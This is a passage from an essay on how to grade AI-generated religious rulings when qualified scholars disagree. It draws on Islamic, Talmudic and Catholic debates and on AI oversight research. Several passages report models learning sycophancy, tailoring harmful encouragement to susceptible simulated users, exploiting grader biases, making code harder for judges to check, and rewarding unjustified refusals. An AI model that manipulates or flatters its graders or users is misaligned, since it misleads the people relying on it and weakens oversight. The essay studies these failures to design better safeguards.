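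Infallibilists held that God has no single ruling for an unsettled case, so every qualified jurist who reasons properly from the evidence is correct. Namazi, in *Ijtihad*, lists among them al-Baqillani, a theologian who died in 1013, and three earlier theologians of the rationalist Mu'tazili movement: Abu al-Hudhayl, Abu Ali al-Jubba'i and his son Abu Hashim. Al-Ghazali took the same side. Fallibilists held that God has one ruling for each case and that a jurist who misses it is wrong, though God excuses him if he did his best. The fallibilists included the Sunni scholars Ibn Furak, al-Isfara'ini and al-Amidi and the Shi'i scholars al-Tusi and al-Hilli.

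Modern accounts disagree about which position most scholars held. Namazi, who argues from the Shi'i side, writes that most Sunni scholars were infallibilists, but *The Classical Juristic Debate* describes most scholars as fallibilists. Even members of one school could disagree about their founder's view. Namazi retells a story in which al-Kasani, a twelfth-century Hanafi jurist, raised his whip against a colleague who claimed that Abu Hanifa had considered every mujtahid correct.

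*The Analysis of the Views of the Ghazali* traces the split between infallibilists and fallibilists to whether the Qur'an and the reports of the Prophet address every case. Infallibilists argued that they don't, because a limited number of revealed laws can't cover an unlimited number of new problems, so God must have left the remaining cases to the jurists' reasoning. Fallibilists replied that the texts do cover every case, at least indirectly. The historian Wael Hallaq describes how this could work in legal theory, with the texts stating some rulings outright and giving indications that lead a jurist to the reasons behind them.

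Infallibilists also cited the Qur'an's story of David and Solomon (21:78–79), who gave different judgements about sheep that had strayed into a field. They argued that neither could have been wrong, because the verse says God gave both of them judgement and knowledge. Al-Amidi answered that this knowledge may have been skill in deriving law, and that David could have had this skill and still misjudged one case. The passage adds that God made Solomon understand the matter, which fits al-Amidi's reading. Infallibilists also cited a saying in which the Prophet compares his Companions to stars and promises guidance to anyone who follows any of them. Since the Companions disagreed, this suggests that conflicting opinions can all guide people correctly. Critics called the report poorly attested, and al-Amidi denied that it applied to every matter.

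Infallibilists had more trouble explaining what a jurist is looking for if there is no ruling to find. Namazi takes this objection from the historian Bernard Weiss. *Methodological Implications of al-Ghazali's View on the Truth and Fallacy of Ijtihad* finds a related conflict between al-Ghazali's case for infallibilism and his account of how jurists establish the legal rationale. If evidence can establish that wine is forbidden because it intoxicates, a jurist who concludes that it is forbidden because of its smell seems to have made a mistake.

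Suppose six of ten Hanafi scholars accept a new ruling and four reject it. If the fallibilists are right, at least four of the ten are wrong, but nobody can be certain which side is wrong. A developer who trains a model towards the majority is then making a reasonable bet, provided that scholars are right more often than not. If the infallibilists are right, the split may contain no error, in which case the same training only teaches the model to avoid a valid verdict.

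A grader can still find plenty of errors under infallibilism. The doctrine covers only qualified jurists whose answers the evidence supports, and only questions that the sources leave open. Khan (2019), in *Difference of Opinion*, likewise limits legitimate difference to subsidiary matters that are subject to interpretation. Infallibilism also applies to rulings, not to the arguments that a grader of derivations marks. Two opposite rulings on cultivated meat might both be correct, yet one could still rest on a verse that the jurist misread.

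### Errors in the Mishnah and errors in weighing

A discussion in the Talmud (Sanhedrin 33a) suggests a grading rule that doesn't require settling the Islamic dispute. The discussion begins with two conflicting passages of the Mishnah. Under one, a court may reopen a case about money, while under the other, a judge's mistaken decision stands and he must pay for the loss himself.

Rav Sheshet is one of several sages who try to reconcile the passages. In Sefaria's translation, he says that the court revokes a judge's decision if he erred in a matter that appears in the Mishnah, but lets it stand if he erred in his deliberation. Ravina asks Rav Ashi whether the first rule also covers errors about the statements of later authorities, including their own. Rav Ashi says that it does, and asks whether Ravina thinks the two of them are reed cutters in a pond.

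Rav Pappa then says an error in deliberation occurs when two authorities disagree, nobody has decided between them, and the judge follows one while general practice follows the other. A note in the *Babylonian Talmud*, another English edition, explains general practice as what most judges do or, on a different reading of the text, the direction of the Talmud's own discussion.

Later authorities extended the category of mistakes that void a decision. According to All Daf's *Sanhedrin Daf 33*, a study guide to the page, Maimonides included mistakes about anything explicit in the Talmud, and the Meiri, a medieval commentator, included mistakes about necessary inferences from it.

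An experimenter could treat marks the same way. If a grader's reason contradicts a source the school accepts, or relies on an inference that plainly doesn't follow, the experimenter returns the mark to the grader for correction. If the reason is a preference between positions the school leaves open, the mark stands, even when most colleagues prefer the other position. For example, the experimenter would return a mark that assumed the Talmud had settled what makes cultivated beef count as meat, but would leave alone a mark that simply favoured Schachter's view over Weiss's.

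The same page shows that mistakes about facts need similar treatment. Rabbi Tarfon ruled that a cow without a womb was unfit to eat, because he thought the animal could not survive, and its owner fed it to the dogs. The sages at Yavneh then permitted such animals, because a physician called Theodos had told them that every cow and sow had its womb removed before leaving Alexandria, to keep the breed from spreading. Rabbi Tarfon expected to lose his donkey in compensation, but Rabbi Akiva told him that a recognised expert does not have to pay. Graders will be more willing to admit such mistakes if experimenters are as lenient with them.

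The rule has a gap for new questions. Rav Pappa can call the judge's choice an error because general practice goes the other way. A new question has no general practice, so this definition of a weighing error can't be applied to it. Graders may also disagree about whether their school has settled a point. The experimenter can reduce that problem by requiring anyone who alleges an error to name the passage that settles the point, and by keeping both marks if colleagues dispute what the passage means.

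### Sixteen law professors

Two studies of secular law show how much graders agree when there is no answer key, and why their agreement can mislead. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen American professors who teach contract law from the same casebook, so they roughly correspond to one school. The team chose 40 questions of the kind students ask after class. Each professor answered about ten questions written by colleagues, spent about three minutes on each, and mostly didn't look anything up. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 at a similar length.

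The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons between pairs of answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student. A few of the pairs contained two AI answers. When the choice was between an AI answer and a colleague's, the professors preferred the AI answer 75.33% of the time, and every professor did so at least 56% of the time. On average, they flagged 12.06% of colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.53% of the AI systems' answers.

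Salinas and colleagues state that the judges were choosing an answer for a student "rather than grading correctness". Most of the questions were also fairly settled, since their writers labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer and only 10 as unclear because the legal standard was vague or authority was missing or in conflict. Two of the ten questions that applied the law to new facts were labelled unclear. In one of these, an aunt offers to replace her nephew's wages if he quits his part-time job, and the student asks whether they have a binding contract.

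The paper treats agreement between the professors as evidence of a shared professional standard. When two of them saw the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a colleague, they made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% on questions with new facts. Salinas and colleagues compare such rates with a minimum, $|1-2p|$, where $p$ is the share of judges who chose the AI answer. But agreement can never fall below this minimum, and even judges who choose at random can exceed it. If four judges toss coins and split two against two, they agree in two of their six pairings, while the minimum is zero.

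A fairer comparison is with the agreement expected by chance, as in Cohen's kappa. Gemini won 74.24% of comparisons on questions with new facts, so two judges who independently picked Gemini at that rate would agree about 62% of the time. The observed agreement was 65%, barely higher, which gives a kappa of about 0.1. On policy questions, the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.35 to 0.4. The professors seem to share some standard, since they were more likely to pick a colleague's answer when the other judges had rated it highly. But there is little sign of that standard on the questions with new facts, which most resemble new rulings.

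Longer answers also won more often, and length was the strongest predictor of the text features the team measured. Those features did not fully explain the preference for AI answers. The rest may come from better legal content, but the study had no independent measure of correctness to confirm this.

### The same tasks graded two ways

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined length more directly. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in respects such as precision and depth. Fifty-one practising lawyers then graded the results. On each task, a lawyer either scored three pieces of work against expert-written criteria or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons.

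The comparisons favoured the work meant to be better 66.9% of the time, while the scores did so only 54.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. Comparing was also faster, taking a median of under two minutes against nearly five for scoring. On about three-quarters of the criteria, work of different quality earned the same points. A list of criteria for rulings could fail in the same way, by awarding points for features found in both sound and unsound derivations.

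However, the document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. A grader who always chose the longer document would have easily beaten the lawyers. Yang and colleagues therefore took 300 comparisons, replaced the weaker document in each with a new version longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge them again. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

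They estimate the effect of length with a simple model. Being longer adds $L$ to a document's chance of winning, being shorter subtracts $L$, and everything else about the excellent document adds $Q$:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over chance was associated with length. Not all of that is bias, because a longer document may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting the weaker document may have improved it in other ways.

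Two lawyers who like long documents will often agree without checking the law. Their agreement shows that they respond to something in common, which could be sound reasoning, length, a confident tone or a habit picked up in training. Similarly, when scholars who trained in the same seminary all approve a derivation, their agreement is good evidence that it meets their shared standard. It is evidence that the ruling is correct only to the extent that derivations meeting that standard tend to produce correct rulings.

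Neither study could separate the four causes of disagreement. Yang and colleagues produced 50 versions of each piece of work, so different lawyers compared the same pair only three times. Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to use the comment box sparingly, which saved time but left few reasons to examine. An experiment on rulings would do better to use fewer derivations, assign more graders to each one and require them to explain their grades.

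### What to record for an unsettled question

Ten graders can give a derivation an average of 5 out of 10 because they all consider it mediocre, or because five give it 9 and five give it 1. A developer who keeps only the average can't tell these cases apart, and a model trained on that average might learn to exploit disagreement among graders.

The Mishnah's editors faced a similar choice about what to keep, and they recorded the opinion of a single sage even when the law followed the majority. According to a passage in tractate Eduyot, which appears in Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5*, they did so because a later court may prefer his opinion and rely on it.

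For an unsettled question, an experimenter should keep every verdict, along with the grader's school, the marks from both readings, the steps the grader rejected and the reason in the grader's own words. When a grader withdraws a mark after seeing a source, the experimenter should keep the old mark next to the new one, because these corrections show which kinds of mistakes graders tend to make.

An entry on cultivated beef might show that six Orthodox graders accepted a derivation's conclusion that people must not eat the meat with milk. Four of them also accepted its argument that the ban is biblical, while two held that the ban is only rabbinic because the meat was never part of an animal. A seventh grader rejected the derivation for ignoring the ban on flesh from a living animal, then withdrew the objection after learning that the cells came from an embryo. An average of the seven marks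 would hide the disagreement about the rationale, and the rationale determines whether someone may cook the meat in milk for a dog.

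## How a model could exploit disagreement among graders

A developer who has collected verdicts on new rulings may want to train a model on them. This can go wrong even if the model intends nothing. If graders score drafts with some habit higher than drafts without it, training makes that habit more common, whether it is citing sources carefully or telling each scholar what he wants to hear.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out mathematically. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's drafts have the habit, and these drafts score $d$ points higher on average than the others. If training pushes only gently towards high scores, the share changes by about

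$$\Delta p \approx \beta\,p(1-p)\,d$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the push. If half of the drafts have the habit and score 0.1 points higher, a push of 1 raises the share from 50% to about 52.5%. A habit that never appears in the drafts can't spread this way, because $p$ is zero. The model's aims don't enter the formula at all.

### The majority ruling crowds out the minority

Suppose 60% of a school's scholars accept ruling A on a new question and 40% accept the opposite ruling, B. A model that always answers A gets approval 60% of the time, while one that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% gets approval only 52% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$). Training for approval therefore moves the model well past the scholars' own split. For example, if A and B start out equally likely and training weights each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its approval rate and $\beta$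 is the strength of training, the model answers A 88% of the time at $\beta = 10$ and 98% at $\beta = 20$.

The most accurate answer is that the school is divided, but a model gains from saying so only if more than 60% of graders approve. Graders who are told to accept or reject a ruling may well reject an answer that doesn't give one. In that case, the model answers A without mentioning B, and a reader can't tell that the question is unsettled.

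A developer may pool comparisons from people who differ in a way the data does not record, such as their school. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if these raters compare every pair of answers equally often and the developer fits a single score to each answer, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

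The rule does not account for how much an answer matters to each person. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 3.2 points, but an answer that mentions it loses four out of five comparisons.

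Borda count doesn't always favour the majority either. Suppose graders compare one draft for A with a good draft and a weak draft for B. The 60% who favour A prefer its draft to both drafts for B, the 40% who favour B prefer both of its drafts to the one for A, and everyone prefers the good draft for B to the weak one. The draft for A wins 60% of its comparisons. The good draft for B wins 40% against A and 100% against the weak draft, an average of 70%, so it ranks first. The mix of drafts that a model happens to produce can therefore affect which ruling training favours.

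Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that graders may also gain by misreporting their views. In this example, the 60% could return A to first place by pretending to prefer the weak draft for B. The good draft's average would fall to 40%, and the weak draft's would rise to only 50%.

Later work applies this concern to current training but adds few measurements. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the same 60:40 split, between raters who like direct answers and raters who like caveats, and notes that the harm compounds for people in the minority on several matters. It compounds for the majority too, because if a school splits 60:40 on ten unrelated questions, only about six scholars in a thousand side with the majority on all ten. A model that always gives the majority ruling would therefore give a combination of rulings that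 almost nobody in the school holds.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. Its results suggest that training on the majority label makes models overconfident on the posts where people disagreed. But with three labels per post, a two-to-one split could come from a difference in values or from one person misreading the post. The study covers one dataset and one family of models, and it only hypothesizes that the result extends to RLHF. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that when several readings are valid, the pooling method determines which of them reach the learning system.

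A developer can keep more of the disagreement by training the scoring model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then tested scoring models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick chatbots into causing harm. A standard model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted a range, and rated each response by the low end of its range, did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two points lower. Predicting a range was not enough by itself, since the same model scored the harmful response higher 32.1% of the time when it did not rate responses by the low end.

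Judging answers about rulings by the bottom of their range of scores would penalise any answer that a large minority rejects. It might favour an honest report of the split or, just as easily, an answer too vague for anyone to reject. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes another approach, in which the developer trains a separate scoring model for each group of graders and tries to raise the score of the least satisfied group. This requires enough graders from each group, and someone has to decide what the groups are.

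### A different answer for each grader

A model can earn approval more than 60% of the time if it can guess which ruling each grader prefers. If it guesses correctly 90% of the time and answers accordingly, its approval rate is 90%. Two graders picked at random would then receive opposite rulings 49% of the time, but neither would notice, because each sees only one answer.

A model is often right to fit its answer to the person asking. A Hanafi who asks about trading iron should get the Hanafi ruling and a Shafi'i the Shafi'i one, and the two answers are consistent if the model names the school each time. But the model contradicts itself if it attributes both rulings to the same school, or changes its reading of a verse to suit the grader.

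Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to earn approval from users simulated by other AI models. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged such behaviour only in them. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

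No real people took part, and the simulated users' backgrounds usually contained obvious clues to their character. The effect persisted, though, even when the background didn't say outright that the user was gullible. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model in ordinary training has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer. It can learn what works on raters in general but can't tailor its answer to a particular one. The exception is when raters write the questions themselves, because a question reveals something about its author. For example, a rabbi who writes "Shabbos" instead of "Shabbat" has probably given the model a clue about his community.

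Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the question and grades the answer. They didn't test this, but they measured how often existing scoring models reward agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the team picked the best-scoring response from larger sets of drafts, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Because this bias favours whatever the user believes, it can reward opposite answers to two users who disagree.

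*ELEPHANT* (2025) found a similar pattern in personal advice. It used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. When other readers had blamed the poster, models still cleared the poster 42% of the time on average. The human preference datasets that developers train on also implicitly rewarded such answers.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested whether models side with both parties to a quarrel. They gave four models 1,000 quarrels, each told once from each side, and asked for a one-word verdict on the teller. DeepSeek's model found neither teller at fault in 82.3% of quarrels through the API, but in 43% through the consumer website. On most other measures and models, the consumer version was more sycophantic. Experimenters should therefore test a model through the interface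 the public uses.

A model can clear both sides without fitting its answer to the person. If it cleared 91% of tellers at random, without reading their stories, it would clear both sides about 83% of the time. A test on rulings could separate the two explanations by keeping the facts and the named school the same and changing only the cues about who is asking. If the ruling changes more often than it does when the same person asks twice, the model is responding to the asker.

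### Asking until someone agrees

Suppose a derivation is so weak that each grader would accept it with a probability of only 0.2. If five graders judge it independently, the probability that at least one accepts it is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

A developer could cause this by accident. A training system might return rejected rulings to the queue for another grader, and keep a ruling as an example of good reasoning once any grader accepts it. Weak derivations would get into the training data two times out of three.

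An acceptance can be evidence for or against a derivation, depending on what else the developer knows. Suppose each grader independently accepts a sound derivation with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.2. If the developer chose one grader in advance, that grader's acceptance is four times as likely for a sound derivation as for a weak one. If the developer knows only that at least one of five graders accepted, the ratio falls to about 1.5. If the record shows that one accepted and four rejected, that result is 64 times as likely for a weak derivation as for a sound one.

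Requiring acceptance from at least three of five graders would pass 94% of these sound derivations and only 6% of the weak ones. But when qualified scholars legitimately disagree, the same requirement removes the minority's ruling. A developer could use the vote to decide only whether the reasoning is sound, not which ruling to choose, as long as graders can judge the two separately.

### The best of sixteen drafts

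Suppose a model writes 16 drafts of a ruling, a grader scores each one, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Each score is the draft's real quality plus the grader's error. If quality and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point, the winner will score about 2.5 points above the average draft. Its real quality will be only about 1.25 points above average, so half of its apparent advantage is error.

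Averaging several graders helps if their errors are independent. With $n$ graders, the share of the winner's advantage that comes from error is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_i^2/n}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_i^2/n}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of quality, $\sigma_s^2$ the variance of errors that all graders share, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of errors particular to each grader. The table assumes that one grader's total error has the same variance as quality.

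| Graders per draft | Error share if no error is shared | Error share if half the error variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 38% |
| 16 | 6% | 35% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 33% |

Disagreement between graders makes this worse if each draft goes to a different person, because the winning draft may just have gone to the most generous grader. Having the same graders mark all 16 drafts removes that advantage, but it doesn't correct errors that all the graders share. Suppose a fifth of the drafts a model writes leave out an inconvenient source, no grader notices, and these drafts always score highest because their arguments look cleaner. The top-scoring draft of the 16 will then have the omission 97% of the time, however many graders mark it.

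The programming part of the study by Wen and colleagues illustrates a shared error. The human judges tried an average of 2.4 simple test cases per program. To imitate them, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, its programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for and were harder to read. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted its programs 18.3 percentage points more often afterwards. Adding judges who relied on simple tests would have done little to catch these errors.

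This study is better evidence of how a shared check can fail than of how often it does. The later review in ICLR Blogposts found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs. The length limit may have led the model to write dense code that people struggle to read. The reviewers did not rerun this part of the study.

Graders can also come to share an error while checking. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read GPT-4's answers to difficult questions and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Scholars who look up sources only after reading a persuasive ruling might likewise become more inclined to approve it. Bowkis and colleagues list such shared biases among human reviewers as one reason many approvals may be little evidence.

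### Collecting dispensations and combining schools

Muslim jurists discussed at length how far believers may go in looking for a scholar who will permit what they want to do. They called seeking out the most lenient opinion on every question *tatabbu' al-rukhas*, the pursuit of dispensations.

In a well-known story, al-Mu'tadid, the caliph in Baghdad at the end of the ninth century, showed the judge Isma'il ibn Ishaq a book that gathered the lenient opinions of many scholars along with their evidence. Isma'il called its author a heretic. The caliph asked whether the reports in it were false. Isma'il answered that they were as people had transmitted them, but that the scholar who permitted intoxicating drinks had not permitted temporary marriage, and the one who permitted temporary marriage had not permitted singing. He said that every scholar makes mistakes and that whoever collects them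 all loses his religion. The caliph had the book burned.

A grader who checked the book one opinion at a time would have found a real scholar behind each. The fault appeared only when someone considered the opinions together. A reviewer can likewise take a model's rulings as a set and ask whether a single scholar of the school could hold all of them. The motives differ, since jurists worried about believers who wanted to escape their duties, and a model has no duties to escape. A model may also learn to be too strict if its graders prefer strict rulings, so the reviewer has to look for a pattern of leniency or strictness. A model that always follows the majority may fail this review without favouring leniency.

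Jurists also restricted *talfiq*, combining the views of more than one school in a single act. In the textbook example, a man washes for prayer, then bleeds and touches a woman. Hanafi jurists hold that bleeding cancels the washing and that touching does not. Shafi'i jurists hold the reverse. If the man follows the Shafi'i view on bleeding and the Hanafi view on touching, he will consider himself fit to pray, although both schools say he must wash again.

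A model can also exploit disagreement by taking one premise from each of two schools and deriving a conclusion that neither accepts. To prevent this, an experimenter can require each derivation to name its school and have one grader from that school judge all of it. Dividing the steps among specialists from different schools would not prevent it, because each might approve his own part. But some jurists accept combinations of schools when there is a real need, and the Ottoman family law of 1917 drew on several schools to give wives more grounds for divorce. A combination might be the best available answer to a new question, so the experimenter should require derivations to disclose combinations and let the graders judge their merit.

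Al-Baji, an eleventh-century Maliki jurist from Muslim Spain, recorded a case in which jurists changed their ruling when they learned whom it affected. A man had rented a share of some land and wanted the right to take over a share that someone else had rented. While he was away, the local jurists followed one report of Malik's opinion and ruled that no such right existed for leases. When he returned and asked them about it, they said they hadn't known the case was his, and all of them ruled in his favour, following a different report. The fourteenth-century jurist al-Shatibi retold this as an example of what happens when jurists treat disagreement as permission to choose among opinions.

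Hiding the asker's identity would have stopped these jurists, and it is the obvious safeguard for a model too. But a mufti is supposed to consider the asker's circumstances. Illness or poverty may properly change a ruling, so an experimenter who removes every personal detail may also remove facts the mufti needs.

### Mixing leniencies and asking a second sage

The Talmud has a similar rule that a person should follow either the school of Hillel or the school of Shammai in both its lenient and its strict rulings (Eruvin 6b–7a). Under this rule, a person who adopts the leniencies of both schools is wicked, and a person who adopts the strict rulings of both is a fool who "walks in darkness", in the words of Ecclesiastes.

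Rav Shizvi, a later sage, limits the criticism of double strictness to rulings that contradict each other, and gives the example of a damaged spine. A human spine transmits ritual impurity only if it is complete enough, and an animal whose spine is too damaged is unfit to eat. Shammai's school counts a spine as deficient when two vertebrae are missing, and Hillel's when one is. Someone who wants to be strict in both cases would contradict himself by treating a human spine with one vertebra missing as complete, so that it transmits impurity, and an animal's spine with one missing as deficient, so that the animal is unfit.

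An experimenter can test for this by finding pairs of questions that depend on the same premise but where graders prefer opposite answers. For cultivated beef, the questions might be whether a person may cook it in milk to feed a dog, and whether a person may eat it if the animal that supplied the cells was not slaughtered. If the model treats the beef as part of the original animal in one answer and as a laboratory product in the other, the difference needs explaining. The two questions are closely matched, but the test detects only contradictions, so a model that consistently applies a bad premise will pass. Differing answers may also be justified, since a scholar such as Nevins may have a good reason to hold that the beef keeps one property of the original cell and loses another.

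The Talmud also deals with people who take the same question to more than one sage (Avodah Zarah 7a). If a sage has declared something forbidden, the questioner may not ask another sage who will permit it. If two sages are present and disagree, the questioner follows the one greater in wisdom and number or, if neither is greater, the stricter one. Rabbi Joshua ben Korha would follow the stricter in biblical law and the more lenient in rabbinic law. These rules fix the tie-breaker before anyone knows how each sage will rule, which is also good practice for experimenters.

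Medieval authorities softened the ban on asking a second sage. Isserles, in his notes to the *Shulchan Aruch*, lets the questioner approach another sage about the same matter as long as he mentions that the first has already forbidden it. The second may overrule the first if the first erred on a point that the sources settle. If the disagreement is a matter of judgement, the second should try to persuade the first to change his mind. A training system that sends a rejected ruling to new graders without telling them it was rejected would break Isserles's condition.

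But telling a second grader about the first verdict also means the two verdicts are no longer independent, as averaging requires. If the second grader defers to the first, two rejections provide little more evidence than one. Commentators explained the Talmud's rule partly by the respect due to the first sage, but an experimenter doesn't want such respect to influence the marks. The experimenter should therefore keep a record of earlier verdicts and show it to a grader only after that grader has given an independent mark. Fixing the number of graders before the first one answers removes any temptation to continue until someone agrees.

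### Probabilism

Catholic theologians argued most fully about how much support an opinion needs before a person may act on it. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican friar who taught at Salamanca, wrote that a person may follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable, a doctrine that became known as probabilism. "Probable" meant supported by good arguments or respected authorities, not more likely than not, so two contradictory opinions could both be probable.

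Probabilists argued that a doubtful law does not bind. In their view, if learned and honest theologians disagreed about whether an act was a sin, a priest hearing confession had no right to impose his own stricter view on the person confessing. The doctrine protected ordinary people from the severity of whichever priest they happened to get.

Some writers went further and held that a single serious author was enough to make an opinion probable. The mathematician Blaise Pascal ridiculed this in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656–57, in which a genial Jesuit finds an author to excuse almost anything. Pascal had a point, because if 20 authors have written on a question and each independently has a 20% chance of permitting the act, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will permit it. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that a person always acts prudently by relying on a probable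 opinion, however slight its probability. In 1690 Alexander VIII condemned the opposite extreme, that a person may not follow even the most probable opinion. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian, proposed a middle position that allows the lenient opinion when the two sides have about equal support.

The grading counterpart is a minimum level of support a ruling must have before the developer rewards it. The lax version would require acceptance from any one grader, and the severe version would require unanimity. The comparison fails because a respected author earned his standing over years of work that others could read, whereas a model can write a plausible argument for either side within seconds. The existence of an argument for a ruling therefore no longer shows that an honest expert found it convincing. Support has to come from graders who judged the argument, and training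 the model on their approval gradually weakens that evidence too.

Innocent XI's decree also condemned relying on merely probable opinions about whether a sacrament would be valid when a safer course was available. A person who acts on a respectable opinion about a duty may be blameless even if the opinion is wrong, but a respectable opinion does not make an invalid baptism valid. Likewise, a reviewer's defensible opinion that an AI system is safe gives no protection if the system turns out to be dangerous.

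### The case for leniency

None of these traditions treated a ruling as suspect just because it was lenient. The Qur'an says God wants ease for people and not hardship (2:185), and a well-known report says that the Prophet, when he had a choice, took the easier course unless it was a sin. The eighth-century jurist Sufyan al-Thawri said that real knowledge is a dispensation from a trustworthy scholar, since anyone can be strict. The fifteenth-century Hanafi jurist Ibn al-Humam found nothing in reason or revelation to stop an ordinary person from following the easier of two qualified scholars' opinions. In 1993 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy accepted dispensations on conditions that include genuine need.

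The Talmud contains a similar preference for showing the strength of the permissive view (Beitzah 2b). Rashi, its leading medieval commentator, explains, much as Sufyan does, that a scholar who permits something must rely on his learning, while anyone can forbid even what the law allows.

Graders who have learned to suspect opinion shopping may reject weak arguments for permission but accept weak arguments for prohibition. A model will then learn that it can score more easily by forbidding, and it will give strict rulings whose reasoning nobody has examined closely. AI developers face the same temptation to accept poorly justified refusals, because a refusal seldom embarrasses a reviewer. An experimenter can check graders for this bias with the same comparison that measures belief bias, by comparing how often they accept flawed derivations of permission and of prohibition.

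## Helping the grader with debate, critique and divided checking

The safeguards so far change how a developer collects and combines verdicts. A developer can also try to improve each verdict by helping the grader. Another AI system can look for flaws in the ruling, or several specialists can share the checking.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Each system states its answer, then they take turns giving reasons and attacking each other's. The judge picks a winner, and the developer rewards that system. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In many experiments, the researchers assign the consultant an answer, which is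 wrong half the time.

The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw will recognise it when somebody points to it. Suppose the opponent finds the flaw in a flawed ruling with probability $f$, and the grader recognises it, once shown, with probability $r$. Debate then exposes the ruling with probability $fr$. But an opponent facing a sound ruling also wants to win and may invent a flaw, which the grader believes with probability $m$. If sound and flawed rulings are equally common, and the grader would otherwise have accepted them all, debate improves the verdicts only when

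$$fr > m$$

With $f = 0.8$, $r = 0.7$ and $m = 0.2$, the grader rejects 56% of flawed rulings and 20% of sound ones, which is a clear gain. If authors get better at hiding flaws and $f$ drops to 0.25, the grader rejects only 17.5% of flawed rulings but still 20% of sound ones. Debate therefore helps only if exposing a flaw is easier than hiding it. One way to hide a flaw, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments, is to make the argument so long that the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step fails.

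Debate is especially attractive for rulings because an opponent who finds a source the answer missed can cite it. The grader can then look up that one passage instead of searching a whole tradition.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

In the early experiments, the judge could not read all the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a long story, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Their model judges were right 76% of the time and their human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. As Recchia and colleagues recount in *Confirmation bias*, Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less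 accurate.

Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy when the judge could see everything. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found this when they had weak models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. When they let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, debate had no consistent advantage overall. It helped when the model had chosen a wrong answer and did some harm when it had chosen a right one.

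Grading a new ruling resembles both kinds of task. A misread verse is in front of the grader, like an error in a visible program, while an omitted source is in a library too large to read, like the hidden story. If the same pattern holds for rulings, debate should help graders more with omissions than with misreadings, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which no model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic then agrees or disagrees, whichever it thinks right, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy condition has no critic. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers.

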